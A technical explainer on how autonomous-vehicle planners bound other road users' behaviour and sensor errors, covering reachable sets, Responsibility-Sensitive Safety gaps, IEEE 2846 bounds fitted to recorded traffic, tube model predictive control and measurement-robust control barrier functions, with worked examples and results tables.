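A set around the reported position of a stopped obstacle stays valid while the autonomous vehicle brakes. If the obstacle is a moving car, the set is out of date within a second, because the other driver can brake, accelerate or change lanes. Planning several seconds ahead therefore requires a set for each future moment that covers both the error in the current reading and what other road users may do up to that moment.

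### How fast the set grows

Suppose perception reports the position of a car ahead to within 1 m. That car is travelling at 15 m/s, and its acceleration stays between −3 and 3 m/s². After *t* seconds, its true position differs from a constant-speed forecast by at most

1 + ½ × 3 × *t*² metres

This range is the car's reachable set along the road. The table gives it as a distance from the reported position. It also gives the range for a driver who may brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s².

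| Time after the reading | Constant-speed forecast | Acceleration within ±3 m/s² | Braking up to 8 m/s², acceleration up to 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m | 12.5 to 17.5 m | 10 to 17 m |
| 2 s | 30 m | 23 to 37 m | 13.1 to 35 m |
| 3 s | 45 m | 30.5 to 59.5 m | 13.1 to 55 m |

If acceleration stays within ±3 m/s², the driver's choices account for 13.5 m of the 14.5 m radius after 3 s, so a better sensor would barely shrink the set. An error of 0.5 m/s in the reported speed would add 1.5 m. In the last column, the near end stays at 13.1 m because a car braking at 8 m/s² stops within 1.9 s and does not then reverse. A calculation that let the car reverse would put the near end at 8 m after 3 s.

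The set also grows sideways. A car in the middle of the next lane has 0.8 m between its side and the lane line. If it can accelerate sideways at 1 m/s², it can cross the line in 1.3 s and move 4.5 m in 3 s, more than a lane's width. A planner that had to avoid this whole set could rarely overtake.

The planner's own car strays from its path too, but its controller corrects those errors and can keep the car within a tube around that path. The controller can't control other drivers, so the planner has to make assumptions about what they will do.

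### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set of such assumptions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop the others from hitting it, so no car can rule out every collision. The goal of RSS is therefore a car that never causes a collision and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

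For a car following another in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)² ÷ (2*b*ᵣ) − *v*ₗ² ÷ (2*b*ₗ)

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*ₗ are the speeds of the rear and lead cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers if it accelerates at *a* throughout its reaction time and then brakes at only *b*ᵣ. The last term is the lead car's stopping distance when it brakes at *b*ₗ.

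The parameters define a perturbation set. The lead car may brake at any rate up to *b*ₗ. The rear car may take up to ρ to react, may accelerate at up to *a* in the meantime, and has brakes that deliver at least *b*ᵣ. The set is a box because the formula allows all four quantities to take their worst values at once.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, and the rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during a 0.5 s reaction time and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. If the lead car may brake at up to 8 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06 = 25.7 m. If the lead car may brake at up to 10 m/s², the rear car needs 28.5 m. With cars 4.5 m long, the larger gap means each car takes up 33.0 m of lane instead of 30.2 m, and the lane carries about 1,640 cars an hour instead of 1,790, a loss of 8.5%.

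With no limit on the lead car's braking, the rear car would have to treat the lead car as stationary, and the gap would be 39.75 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of limit as a trade-off, because a higher limit makes the assumption fail less often but makes driving more defensive. They argue that regulators should set the values, because the values determine what a driver may assume about others. If the lead car brakes harder than the limit, their proof no longer applies.

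The formula treats the gap and both speeds as exact, so a designer has to add a margin for error. If the gap may be 1 m shorter than reported and each speed may be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the 25.7 m gap has to grow to 29.9 m. The formula also assumes that the brakes reach full strength at once, so the designer has to add distance for the delay. In a driver model that *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes, braking builds up at 12.65 m/s³. At that rate the rear car needs 0.3 s to reach 4 m/s² and travels about 2.5 m further.

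In some situations, the planner also has to assume that other drivers will help avoid a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, notes that two cars driving towards each other in one lane share this responsibility. With the same speeds and limits as before, they must be at least 79.5 m apart when their reaction times begin. This distance is safe only if the other driver reacts within 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s² or more.

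### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

The engineering association IEEE lists assumptions of this kind in its standard 2846-2022. In an overview of the standard, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard names the quantities that a safety model has to bound in each of several common situations.

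| Other road user | Quantities to bound include |
|---|---|
| Ahead in the same lane | Maximum braking |
| Behind in the same lane | Maximum acceleration, minimum braking, maximum response time |
| Alongside | Maximum sideways speed and acceleration, maximum response time |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crossing | Maximum speed, maximum turning rate, maximum response time |

The overview gives these bounds as symbols, so designers have to supply the numbers. A companion guide, 3321-2024 (IEEE, 2024), covers how to choose values and update them as a situation develops. IEEE's working group puts perception and prediction errors outside the scope of the IEEE 2846 standard, so a designer who follows it still needs a separate set for sensor errors, which determines the starting radius of the reachable set.

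### Fitting the bounds to recorded traffic

The simplest way to get the numbers is to take the most extreme value in a set of recordings. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) did this for four of the IEEE situations, using almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the lead vehicle never braked harder than 2.01 m/s².

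Their results show several problems with this method. A sample of ordinary driving may not contain an emergency stop. The definition of a situation can also exclude dangerous cases. For vehicles alongside, the largest sideways speed was 0.31 m/s, but that situation includes only road users whose paths are not expected to cross, which leaves out vehicles that cut in. For vehicles behind, the minimum braking was 0.0001 m/s², which in effect assumes that the driver behind may not brake at all. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) warns that this can happen even when emergency braking is necessary, but a planner that always allowed for it could never slow down safely in front of another car.

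Basing the set on a single extreme observation can also make it too large. The fastest of 1,464 crossing pedestrians in the Aachen data moved at 8.24 m/s, or 30 km/h. IEEE's overview cites studies in which walkers reached 1.8 m/s and joggers 4.0 m/s. At 15 m/s, the car reaches a point 25 m ahead in 1.67 s. In that time a walker covers 3 m, a jogger 6.7 m, and the fastest Aachen pedestrian 13.7 m. If the set assumed 13.7 m for every pedestrian, the planner would have to allow for almost everyone on the pavement running into the road.

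De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, instead choose how often drivers may exceed the bound. They used 63 hours of driving by 20 experienced drivers on a fixed route. A lead vehicle slowed down 1,300 times during those hours, or 20.6 times an hour. If drivers may exceed the bound once in ten hours, it must cover all but one in 206 of these events.

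They estimated the bound first by smoothing all the recorded cases into a continuous distribution, and then by fitting a curve only to the hardest 10% of braking. For a bound exceeded once in ten hours, the estimates were 3.01 and 2.34 m/s², respectively. For a bound exceeded once in 100 hours, which is longer than the recordings, they were 5.41 and 3.36 m/s².

The gap between the two estimates shows how little can be learned about rare events from 63 hours of data. Extended further, the curve for hard braking predicts deceleration above 8 m/s² about once in 280,000 hours. If its shape parameter, which controls how quickly extremes become rarer, were 0.2 instead of the fitted 0.05, the estimate would be about once in 1,200 hours. Even an event that each car encounters only once in 100 hours would happen ten times an hour for a company with 1,000 cars on the road.

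Their bounds for cars that cut in raise a different problem. At a frequency of once in 100 hours, the range includes gaps as short as 0.9 m and cars travelling at a tenth of the follower's speed. Because the range is a box, it allows both together. No planner can stop a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s from hitting a car that appears 0.9 m ahead at 1.5 m/s. RSS assigns responsibility for such cases to the driver who cuts in recklessly, so the planner does not have to guard against them. This limits the set by how other drivers ought to behave, even though a reckless driver can still cause a collision.

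### Legal limits and observed extremes

Regulators generally assume harder braking than these recordings contain. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the parameters of a safety model in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. In this model, the vehicle ahead brakes at up to 7 m/s². IEEE's overview quotes a German rule that assumes 10 m/s². The quotation dates from January 2022, before the final regulation of June 2022, so a designer should check it against the current text.

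Researchers who calibrate RSS on recorded driving get a wide range of values. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) uses three versions of RSS, two of them calibrated this way, with limits of 4.585, 7 and 8.086 m/s² for the lead vehicle.

The table shows how these limits affect the gap in the worked example. In the first row, the cars come closest while both are still moving, so the gap is calculated for that moment instead of from the formula.

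| Basis for the limit | Lead car's braking | Gap at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value recorded by Certad and colleagues | 2.01 m/s² | 1.5 m |
| Exceeded once in 100 hours, curve for hard braking | 3.36 m/s² | 6.3 m |
| Exceeded once in 100 hours, smoothed distribution | 5.41 m/s² | 19.0 m |
| UN safety model | 7 m/s² | 23.7 m |
| German rule | 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |

Part of the difference arises because De Gelder and Op den Camp's figures are averages over a whole braking manoeuvre. They model the lead vehicle's speed as a sine curve, for which peak braking is 57% higher than the average, so an average of 5.41 m/s² means a peak of about 8.5 m/s². The legal figures are also closer to what a car's brakes can do, whereas the recordings show how hard drivers needed to brake while they were being recorded.

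The legal figures are the safer choice for the lead car's braking. A rear car that kept a gap of 6.3 m could hit the lead car at a relative speed of 29 km/h if the lead car braked at 8 m/s². Raising the limit from 5.41 to 10 m/s² adds 9.5 m to the gap, and there is usually room for that outside dense traffic.

The UN regulation also sets minimum gaps directly. Its table, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, requires 1.5 s at 50 km/h and 1.6 s at 60 km/h. Interpolating to 54 km/h (15 m/s) gives 23.1 m, close to the RSS gap for 7 m/s². According to guidance in the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union (2021), the EU's official journal, a car following 2 s behind can avoid a collision when the lead car suddenly brakes at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²). At 15 m/s, a 2 s gap is 30 m, slightly more than the 28.3 m RSS requires for the same braking.

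### Learning the set while driving

Fixed bounds are the same for a cautious driver and an erratic one. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for forecasting traffic, instead estimates RSS parameters such as maximum acceleration and braking from each road user's past movement. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use the same idea to calculate reachable sets during the drive.

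Their planner works out the acceleration of each nearby vehicle from successive observations and draws the smallest ellipse that contains all the values so far. If a new value falls outside the ellipse, the planner enlarges it. The reachable set then grows step by step:

*R*ₖ₊₁ = *A* *R*ₖ ⊕ *B* *U*

*R*ₖ is the set of possible positions and velocities after *k* steps, starting from the perception error, and *U* is the learned ellipse of accelerations. The matrix *A* moves the vehicle forward at its current velocity, and *B* converts acceleration into changes in position and velocity. The symbol ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. The resulting set is usually not an ellipsoid, so the planner encloses it in one to keep the calculation fast.

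In the simulations, the planner initially assumed accelerations of ±0.2 m/s² along the road. Over its 4 s horizon, that adds 1.6 m to the radius, whereas a worst-case version that assumes ±3 m/s² adds 24 m.

The planner also calculates two paths at once, an approach called *contingency planning*. The nominal path avoids only the positions other vehicles are predicted to occupy if they keep a constant speed, while the fallback path avoids their entire reachable sets. The two paths are identical for the first 0.4 s, and the planner calculates new ones before they separate, so the car can make progress along the nominal path while a safe alternative remains available. If the planner cannot find a new solution, the car can continue along the previous safe path or, as a last resort, make an emergency stop.

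Yang and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on recorded motorway traffic, in which a vehicle changed lanes, paused and then cut in abruptly. They ran each planner 33 times.

| Planner | Collisions | Closest distance | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-speed prediction only | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s |
| Worst-case set with fallback path | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s |
| Learned set with a single path | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.3 m/s |
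| Learned set with fallback path | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s |

The complete method drove 23% faster than the worst-case planner and had no collisions. The learned set alone does not explain the higher speed, because the planner that had to keep a single path clear of the learned sets was the slowest of the four. That planner also used different optimisation software, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the fallback path. All the runs replayed one cut-in with small changes in timing, and zero collisions in 33 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of almost 9%.

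In a simulated intersection, extending the shared segment from 0.4 s to 1.6 s or more made the car slow down until the other driver's intention became clear. The team also tested the method on one-tenth-scale cars, one of which cut into the other's path. The learned set grew quickly when that car drove erratically and stayed smaller when it drove steadily. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so these tests provide little evidence about errors in on-board perception.

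The safety guarantee depends on other drivers staying within the learned sets. For continuous driving, the proof also requires the time between updates to exceed the planning horizon, which was 4 s in the simulations. A driver who does something new triggers an update, so the guarantee can lapse when it matters most. Also, ten minutes of steady cruising doesn't show how hard a lead driver might brake.

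A designer can close this gap by including worst-case accelerations in the initial set, but the set never shrinks in this method, so the planner would be as cautious as the worst-case version. A reasonable compromise is to fix the limit on a lead car's braking at a legal or physical value and learn only the behaviour for which assuming the worst case would make driving impractical, such as sideways movement in the next lane.

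*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* uses a generative model to produce a limited number of paths that could lead to a collision, instead of calculating a full reachable set. The planner then maximises the autonomous vehicle's smallest distance from any of these paths. This is less restrictive than avoiding everything the other car could do, but it does not guarantee safety against a dangerous path that the model fails to generate.

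### Keeping the perturbed paths drivable

A set can also be too large because it contains movements that no vehicle could make. Suppose a designer takes a recorded path with a position every 0.1 s and lets each position shift independently by up to 5 cm. Moving a single point by 5 cm changes the implied acceleration there by 10 m/s². With shifts of 50 cm, the change is 100 m/s², about ten times what a car can achieve.

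Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) address this problem in research on attacks against trajectory predictors, the software that forecasts where other vehicles will go. In these attacks, another vehicle drives slightly differently in order to mislead the forecast. Following earlier work, they change the vehicle's acceleration and the curvature of its path instead of its positions. A simple model of vehicle motion then converts the changed values into a path:

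new speed = speed + acceleration × time step

new heading = heading + speed × curvature × time step

The new speed and heading determine the next position. If the acceleration and curvature stay within a real vehicle's limits, a real vehicle could follow the whole path. The limit on curvature must depend on speed. A bend with a radius of 20 m requires a sideways acceleration of 1.25 m/s² at 5 m/s but 11.25 m/s² at 15 m/s, which is beyond the grip of an ordinary car.

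Earlier attacks changed only the vehicle's past movement. Schumann and colleagues point out that this can make the test meaningless. For example, a vehicle may intend to turn left, and the altered past may make the predictor forecast that it won't. If the alteration also leaves the vehicle unable to turn left, the forecast is correct. They therefore constrain the future path as well, so that the vehicle can still carry out its original manoeuvre. These attacks significantly increased prediction errors and collision rates for the predictor they tested. In some cases, the predictor forecast a safe path for a vehicle that was about to collide with the car.

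A designer should apply these limits to the true path, not to the sensor readings. A lidar reading can jump by 5 cm between frames even though the vehicle cannot, so a set that required the readings to form a drivable path would exclude ordinary noise. The full set combines every drivable path with every permitted sensor error.

The same distinction matters when a planner learns accelerations from observations. If the error in each speed reading has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the acceleration calculated from two readings 0.08 s apart has a standard deviation of 1.8 m/s², far more than the ±0.2 m/s² range that Yang and colleagues' planner started with. They filtered the readings first, but noise can still enlarge the learned set. When they replaced the simulated Gaussian noise with noise that had occasional extreme errors, the planner still avoided collisions, but its mean speed fell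 from 19.3 to 14.6 m/s.

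## Using the set in a robust controller

A car's controller computes a new steering and braking command many times a second, so it has no time to simulate every error in the perturbation set. Two common methods avoid the need to do so. Robust model predictive control plans a path with enough margin for every error in the set. A safety filter corrects the planner's command only if that command could make the car unsafe.

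### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then replans. Each time, it searches for the lowest-cost sequence of commands that satisfies constraints such as staying within the lane lines. The cost usually penalises straying from a reference path and using strong control inputs.

With a short planning horizon, a car can detect a danger too late to stop. Suppose the car plans 1 s ahead and brakes with no reaction time. At 15 m/s it covers 15 m in that second, so holding its speed looks safe until the obstacle is 15 m away. But the car needs 18.75 m to stop.

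The usual remedy, described in *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Benders, Ferranti and Köhler, 2025), is to make every plan end in a *terminal set*. From any state in this set, a simple known controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. For the car, the set could contain the speeds and distances from which it can still stop before the obstacle. The terminal set also ensures that the car has a valid plan at the next step, a property called *recursive feasibility*, because the car can follow the rest of the old plan and add one step of the simple controller.

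The argument no longer holds if the car is not where the plan predicted or, as Benders and colleagues note, if other road users leave the sets the plan assumed for them. Handling errors in the car's own motion requires a different tool, the tube.

### Shrinking the constraints by a tube

Tube MPC compares the true motion with the planned motion. Let *x* be the true state, *x̄* the planned state, *ū* the planned command and *w* the disturbance during one step:

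true: *x*(next) = *A* *x* + *B* *u* + *w*

planned: *x̄*(next) = *A* *x̄* + *B* *ū*

The car adds a correction to the planned command in proportion to its deviation from the plan, so *u* = *ū* + *K*(*x* − *x̄*). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the deviation *e* = *x* − *x̄*:

*e*(next) = (*A* + *BK*) *e* + *w*

The planned command has cancelled out, so the same bound on the deviation applies to every path the car might plan, and the designer can calculate it in advance. This bound defines a *tube*, a band around the planned path that the car never leaves as long as *w* stays within its set. The controller tightens every constraint by the size of the tube and then plans as if there were no disturbance. If the planned path satisfies the tighter constraints, the true path satisfies the original ones. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing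 via Contraction Analysis* (2026) notes that this keeps the computation small because the controller optimises only one trajectory.

In the running example, the car has 0.8 m between each side and the lane line. Suppose the steering removes 20% of any sideways deviation at each step, while wind, road slope and tyre slip add up to 0.05 m:

*e*(next) = 0.8 *e* + *w*, with |*w*| ≤ 0.05 m

The deviation stops growing at the radius *r* where the correction balances the largest disturbance. At that radius, *r* = 0.8*r* + 0.05, so *r* = 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25 m. The tube extends 0.25 m to each side of the planned path, so the planner's clearance shrinks from 0.8 m to 0.55 m.

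| Largest disturbance per step | Tube on each side | Clearance left for planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m | 0.10 m | 0.70 m |
| 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.55 m |
| 0.10 m | 0.50 m | 0.30 m |
| 0.16 m | 0.80 m | 0 |

At a disturbance of 0.16 m, the planner can follow only the exact centre of the lane, and any larger disturbance leaves it with no valid plan. Without the steering correction, the deviation would be *e*(next) = *e* + *w*, and 16 pushes of 5 cm in the same direction would put the car on the lane line.

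The correction uses some of the available steering. In the example, it moves the car sideways by up to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 m per step, so the planner must reserve enough steering for this. Tube MPC therefore tightens the limits on the commands as well as on the position.

A single disturbance outside the set does not necessarily cause an accident. If the car is already 0.25 m off its path and a gust pushes it by 0.3 m instead of 0.05 m, the deviation reaches 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.5 m, and the car is still inside the lane. If later disturbances stay within the set, the deviation falls to at most 0.33 m after five more steps.

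### Tubes that change size

A *rigid* tube has the same radius over the whole horizon. This wastes room at the start of the plan if the car begins exactly on its path, because the deviation takes time to build up. In the example, the deviation can reach 0.05 m after one step, 0.09 m after two, 0.17 m after five and 0.22 m after ten. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) uses a tube that grows in this way for a two-wheeled inverted pendulum. At each step the new radius is 0.815 times the old one plus the radius after the first step, so the tube levels off at 5.4 times its first-step radius. For the car, the factor is 5.

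The tube's size can also depend on how the car is driving. The controller in *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks* (2026) predicts this size along with the car's motion. The tube grows during aggressive manoeuvres and tends to shrink afterwards, so the optimiser can trade accurate path tracking against stability. If the lateral disturbance in the running example fell from 0.05 to 0.02 m per step after a hard manoeuvre, the tube would shrink from 0.25 to 0.15 m within five steps and eventually to 0.10 m.

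In *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles*, Lee (2026) treats the curvature of the road as the disturbance and adjusts the margins to it. Lee calculates a table of tightened limits for different curvatures in advance. The controller then looks up the limits for the curvature that its camera detects, instead of always using those for the sharpest bend. It also estimates the disturbance and steers against it, which removes the steady sideways error that a bend would otherwise cause. In simulations at 20 m/s, the car stayed within 2.5 cm of the lane centre with every solver Lee compared. The solvers took between 0.8 and 7.4 ms on average, less than the 10 ms time step. However, because the margin depends on the camera, if the camera underestimates a bend, the car steers badly and has too little margin at the same time.

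### Adding errors in the estimated state

So far the car has known its exact deviation from the plan. In practice it corrects its steering using a position estimate that is itself wrong. Suppose the estimate of its lateral position has an error *n* of up to 0.1 m:

*e*(next) = *e* − 0.2(*e* + *n*) + *w* = 0.8 *e* − 0.2 *n* + *w*

The two errors now add up to 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 m per step. The tube grows to 0.07 ÷ 0.2 = 0.35 m and leaves 0.45 m for planning.

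Stronger steering makes the tube narrower but reacts more to measurement errors. If the correction removes 50% of the measured deviation at each step, the tube extends only 0.20 m to each side. But the steering reserve rises from 0.09 to 0.15 m per step, because the car also steers against deviations that do not exist.

*Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* handles both errors with an *observer*. This is software that predicts the next state from a model and then corrects the prediction using the latest camera reading. The method splits the true state into three parts:

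true state = planned state + (estimate − planned state) + (true state − estimate)

The designer finds one set for the estimate's deviation from the plan and another for the estimation error, then shrinks the constraints by the sum of the two. Adding separate bounds is simple, but it can shrink the constraints more than necessary. In the example, the car is never more than 0.35 m from its path, and the estimation error is at most 0.1 m. The estimate can therefore be up to 0.45 m from the plan, when both are in the same direction. Adding the 0.1 m bound on the estimation error to this shrinks the constraints by 0.55 m, which is 0.2 m more than the car's largest deviation.

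The team tested the design on a small wheeled robot in a 2 m by 2 m area, with a camera overhead. A neural network trained on 3,000 images estimated the robot's position. To build the noise set, the team measured the network's errors on 200 more images and enclosed 95% of them in a zonotope, here a box with half-widths of 4.9 and 6.7 cm. The box is centred 1 mm from zero in one direction and 5 mm in the other, because the method does not assume that the errors average to zero. The team allowed 10 cm for the estimation error and 20 cm for the deviation from the plan, which leaves the planner 0.7 m of the 1 m on each side of the area's centre.

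The researchers compared this controller with one designed for Gaussian noise. The objective to be minimized, which combined distance from the target with control effort, was 27% lower for the new design (9,020 versus 12,320). The Gaussian design also sometimes produced larger estimation errors.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise set, because the two controllers used different gains and, according to the paper, the Gaussian design is highly sensitive to the designer's choice of weights. Bias in the camera errors probably explains little of the difference, since the set is centred so close to zero.

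The noise set also covers only 95% of single readings, so the guarantee is weaker over the robot's 12-step plan. If the errors were independent, all 12 readings would fall inside the set only 54% of the time. In a separate simulation, the researchers drew the noise from a heavy-tailed Laplace distribution, about 24% of which lies outside the set they used. The observer still performed well, which shows some tolerance of larger errors but does not confirm the guarantee.

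### Holding a command for longer

Between updates, the car carries out its last command whatever happens around it. *Safe Adaptive-Sampling Control via Robust M-Step Hold Model Predictive Control* (Schutz, Vallon and Borrelli, 2026) studied how this affects safety in a simulation of one car following another. The following car updated its acceleration every 0.1, 0.5 or 1 s. Both cars could accelerate or brake at up to 4 m/s², and the gap had to stay above 5 m. The lead car changed speed at random for 15 s and then braked to a stop.

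The following car stopped safely in all three cases, but it kept a larger gap when it held its commands for longer. The set of possible positions of the lead car grows during the hold, and the following car can't respond until the hold ends. The controller therefore tightens its constraints to allow for everything the lead car might do during the hold.

For a rough estimate, suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, the lead car brakes just after an update, and the following car holds its speed until the next one. If both brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by 1.5 m when updates are 0.1 s apart and by 15 m when they are 1 s apart. Slow computation also shrinks the gap. The controller of Srinivasan and colleagues took about 130 ms per step, in which a car at 15 m/s travels about 2 m.

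Longer holds save computation, so Schutz and colleagues let the controller change the length of the hold while driving. The car can switch to a shorter hold at any update if the current hold is a multiple of the new one, because every state that is safe with the longer hold is also safe with the shorter one. Before switching to a longer hold, the controller must check that the current state allows it, and may first have to increase the gap. They assume exact measurements of the gap and both speeds, so a real car would need an extra margin for sensor errors.

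### Control barrier functions

A safety filter needs a rule for deciding which commands are dangerous. A *control barrier function* *h* provides one. It is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe region, and the filter allows only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, *h* may fall quickly. As *h* approaches zero, the condition allows it to fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, describe this as requiring the system to slow down as it nears the boundary. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the planner asked for.

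For the car, *h* can be the margin that would be left after braking, *d* − 0.5*v* − *v*²/12, where *d* is the gap and *v* the speed. If the car brakes at *b* m/s², the margin changes at a rate of −*v* + (0.5 + *v*/6)*b*. With α = 1 per second, the condition at 15 m/s and 40 m is

−15 + 3*b* ≥ −13.75

so the car must brake at 0.42 m/s² or more. At the boundary, where the margin is zero, it would have to brake at 5 m/s², which is within the 6 m/s² that its brakes can deliver. At any other speed the requirement at the boundary also stays below 6 m/s², so a safe command always exists when the measurements are exact.

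### Two repairs for an uncertain state

The calculation used the reported gap and speed. Suppose the gap may be wrong by 2 m and the speed by 0.5 m/s. A designer can correct for this in either of two ways:

- Require the condition for the whole set. The command must satisfy the condition at every state in *U*(*ŝ*).
- Tighten the condition at the estimate. The filter checks only the reported state but demands a surplus ρ, so the condition becomes d*h*/d*t* + α*h* ≥ ρ.

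In the example, the worst state in the set is a gap of 38 m and a speed of 15.5 m/s, and the whole-set condition requires braking at 1.71 m/s².

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, chose to tighten the condition at the estimate, because the whole-set version can be hard to check and to include in an efficient optimisation. They calculate the surplus as

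ρ = ε (*L*₁ + *L*₂ + *L*₃ |*u*|)

where ε is the largest possible error in the state and |*u*| is the size of the command, here the braking *b*. The constants *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃ are the fastest rates at which three quantities can change with the state: the part of d*h*/d*t* that does not depend on the command, the term α*h*, and the effect of the command on *h*. Multiplying each rate by the error gives the most that the condition could be off by.

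| Condition | Braking required at 15 m/s, 40 m from the obstacle |
|---|---|
| Reported state treated as exact | 0.42 m/s² |
| Safe for the whole set | 1.71 m/s² |
| Tightened, separate limits for gap and speed | 1.81 m/s² |
| Tightened, one Euclidean radius as in Dean and colleagues' formula | 3.76 m/s² |

Most of the extra braking in the last row comes from using one radius for both variables, which allows speed errors of about 2 m/s, four times the real limit.

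When errors are large, there may be no command that satisfies the tightened condition. Dean and colleagues describe a common fix, which is to let the filter violate the condition at a high penalty. The filter then always returns a command but no longer guarantees safety. They also rearrange the condition to calculate the largest perception error tolerable in each state, which shows where an engineer needs to collect more training images.

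In simulation, a regression model trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated the position and tilt of a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeler. With an assumed limit of 0.2 on the estimation error, the robust filter kept the Segway in its safe region, but a standard filter did not. The actual error reached 0.201 in the robust run, slightly above the limit, without causing a failure.

Cosner and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real Segway, which drove at 1 m/s towards a line it must not cross. They allowed for a position error of 0.4 m. With a standard filter, the Segway crossed the line although its estimated position did not. With the robust filter, both the true and estimated positions stayed on the safe side. The robust filter also predicted the result of a backup manoeuvre over the next second, to keep the Segway away from states in which its motors could no longer stop it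 in time.

### Why a filter can stall in front of an obstacle

The whole-set condition works well when the same action is right for every state in the set. For example, more braking is safer at every possible distance to the obstacle, so the car can brake for the shortest one.

Steering is different because the safer direction can depend on the position error. Suppose a drone flies straight at a pillar and its lateral position estimate may be off by 30 cm in either direction. It is safer to steer toward the side of the pillar's centre that the drone is actually on. A command that has to be safe whichever side the drone is on can't steer strongly either way, so the drone slows down and may never get past. A car faces the same conflict if it could pass an obstacle on either side.

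A filter that tightens the condition at the estimate is less affected by this, because it uses only one direction to the pillar. But Rober and colleagues found that existing filters of this type tend to allow more collisions as the error grows, so they designed two new ones.

Their DMR-CBF splits the barrier condition into a part that does not depend on the command and one that does. It takes the worst value of the first part over the whole set, but evaluates the effect of the command only at the estimate. The filter therefore allows for the pillar being closer than reported, while still choosing the steering direction based on the estimate. In the braking example, it would require 1.76 m/s².

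The NMR-CBF replaces the search for the worst value with a neural network that takes the estimate and the error limits and outputs the required surplus. The network first learns to imitate the DMR-CBF, then trains further on simulated runs, with penalties for entering the unsafe region and for changing the planner's commands more than necessary.

### What the new filters guarantee

The DMR-CBF has a *certificate*, a calculation that can prove a chosen command is safe for every state in the set. After choosing the command, the filter calculates how much weaker its effect could be at another state in the set. If the barrier condition has enough surplus to cover that loss, the command is safe. The NMR-CBF has no certificate, and its network may set the required surplus too low in situations unlike its training data.

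The certificate can fail for a safe command. When the filter has to correct a command, it normally makes the smallest correction that satisfies its condition, which leaves no surplus. The certificate then holds only if the command has its weakest effect at the estimated state. In the braking example, a given amount of braking adds slightly less margin at lower speeds, so the check fails at 1.76 m/s², although that command is safe for the whole set. It would pass at 1.81 m/s². Rober and colleagues do not report how often the check passed in their experiments.

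### The drone and robot experiments

The drone simulations used 1,000 flights per setting and an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. Each flight had a constant error in the state estimate, drawn at random from the permitted range. At an error radius of 0.1, no robust filter allowed a collision. The table gives the results at 0.3, where the position error can exceed the obstacle's radius.

| Filter | Treatment of the error | Collisions | Out of time | Mean time to goal | Computing time per step |
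|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 81.9% | 0% | 4.33 s | 0.01 ms |
| Standard | Estimate treated as exact | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| R-CBF, setting 0.2 | Tightened by a fixed rule | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| R-CBF, setting 1.0 | Tightened by a fixed rule | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| R-CBF-QP | Tightening adapts to the error | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Duality CBF | Safe for the whole set | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
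| DMR-CBF | Worst case only for the part independent of the command | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | Learned surplus | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

The three filters that tighten the condition at the estimate failed in 3.8 to 15.7% of flights, and two of them did little better than the standard filter. The two R-CBF versions use settings the designer fixes in advance, so they do not adapt to the size of the error. R-CBF-QP adapts its settings, but beyond a certain error it guarantees safety only for an enlarged region that includes some unsafe states.

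Both new filters avoided every collision and took at most 0.08 s (about 2%) longer than the standard filter. The Duality CBF also avoided every collision but took 45 ms per step, roughly 20 times as long as the DMR-CBF.

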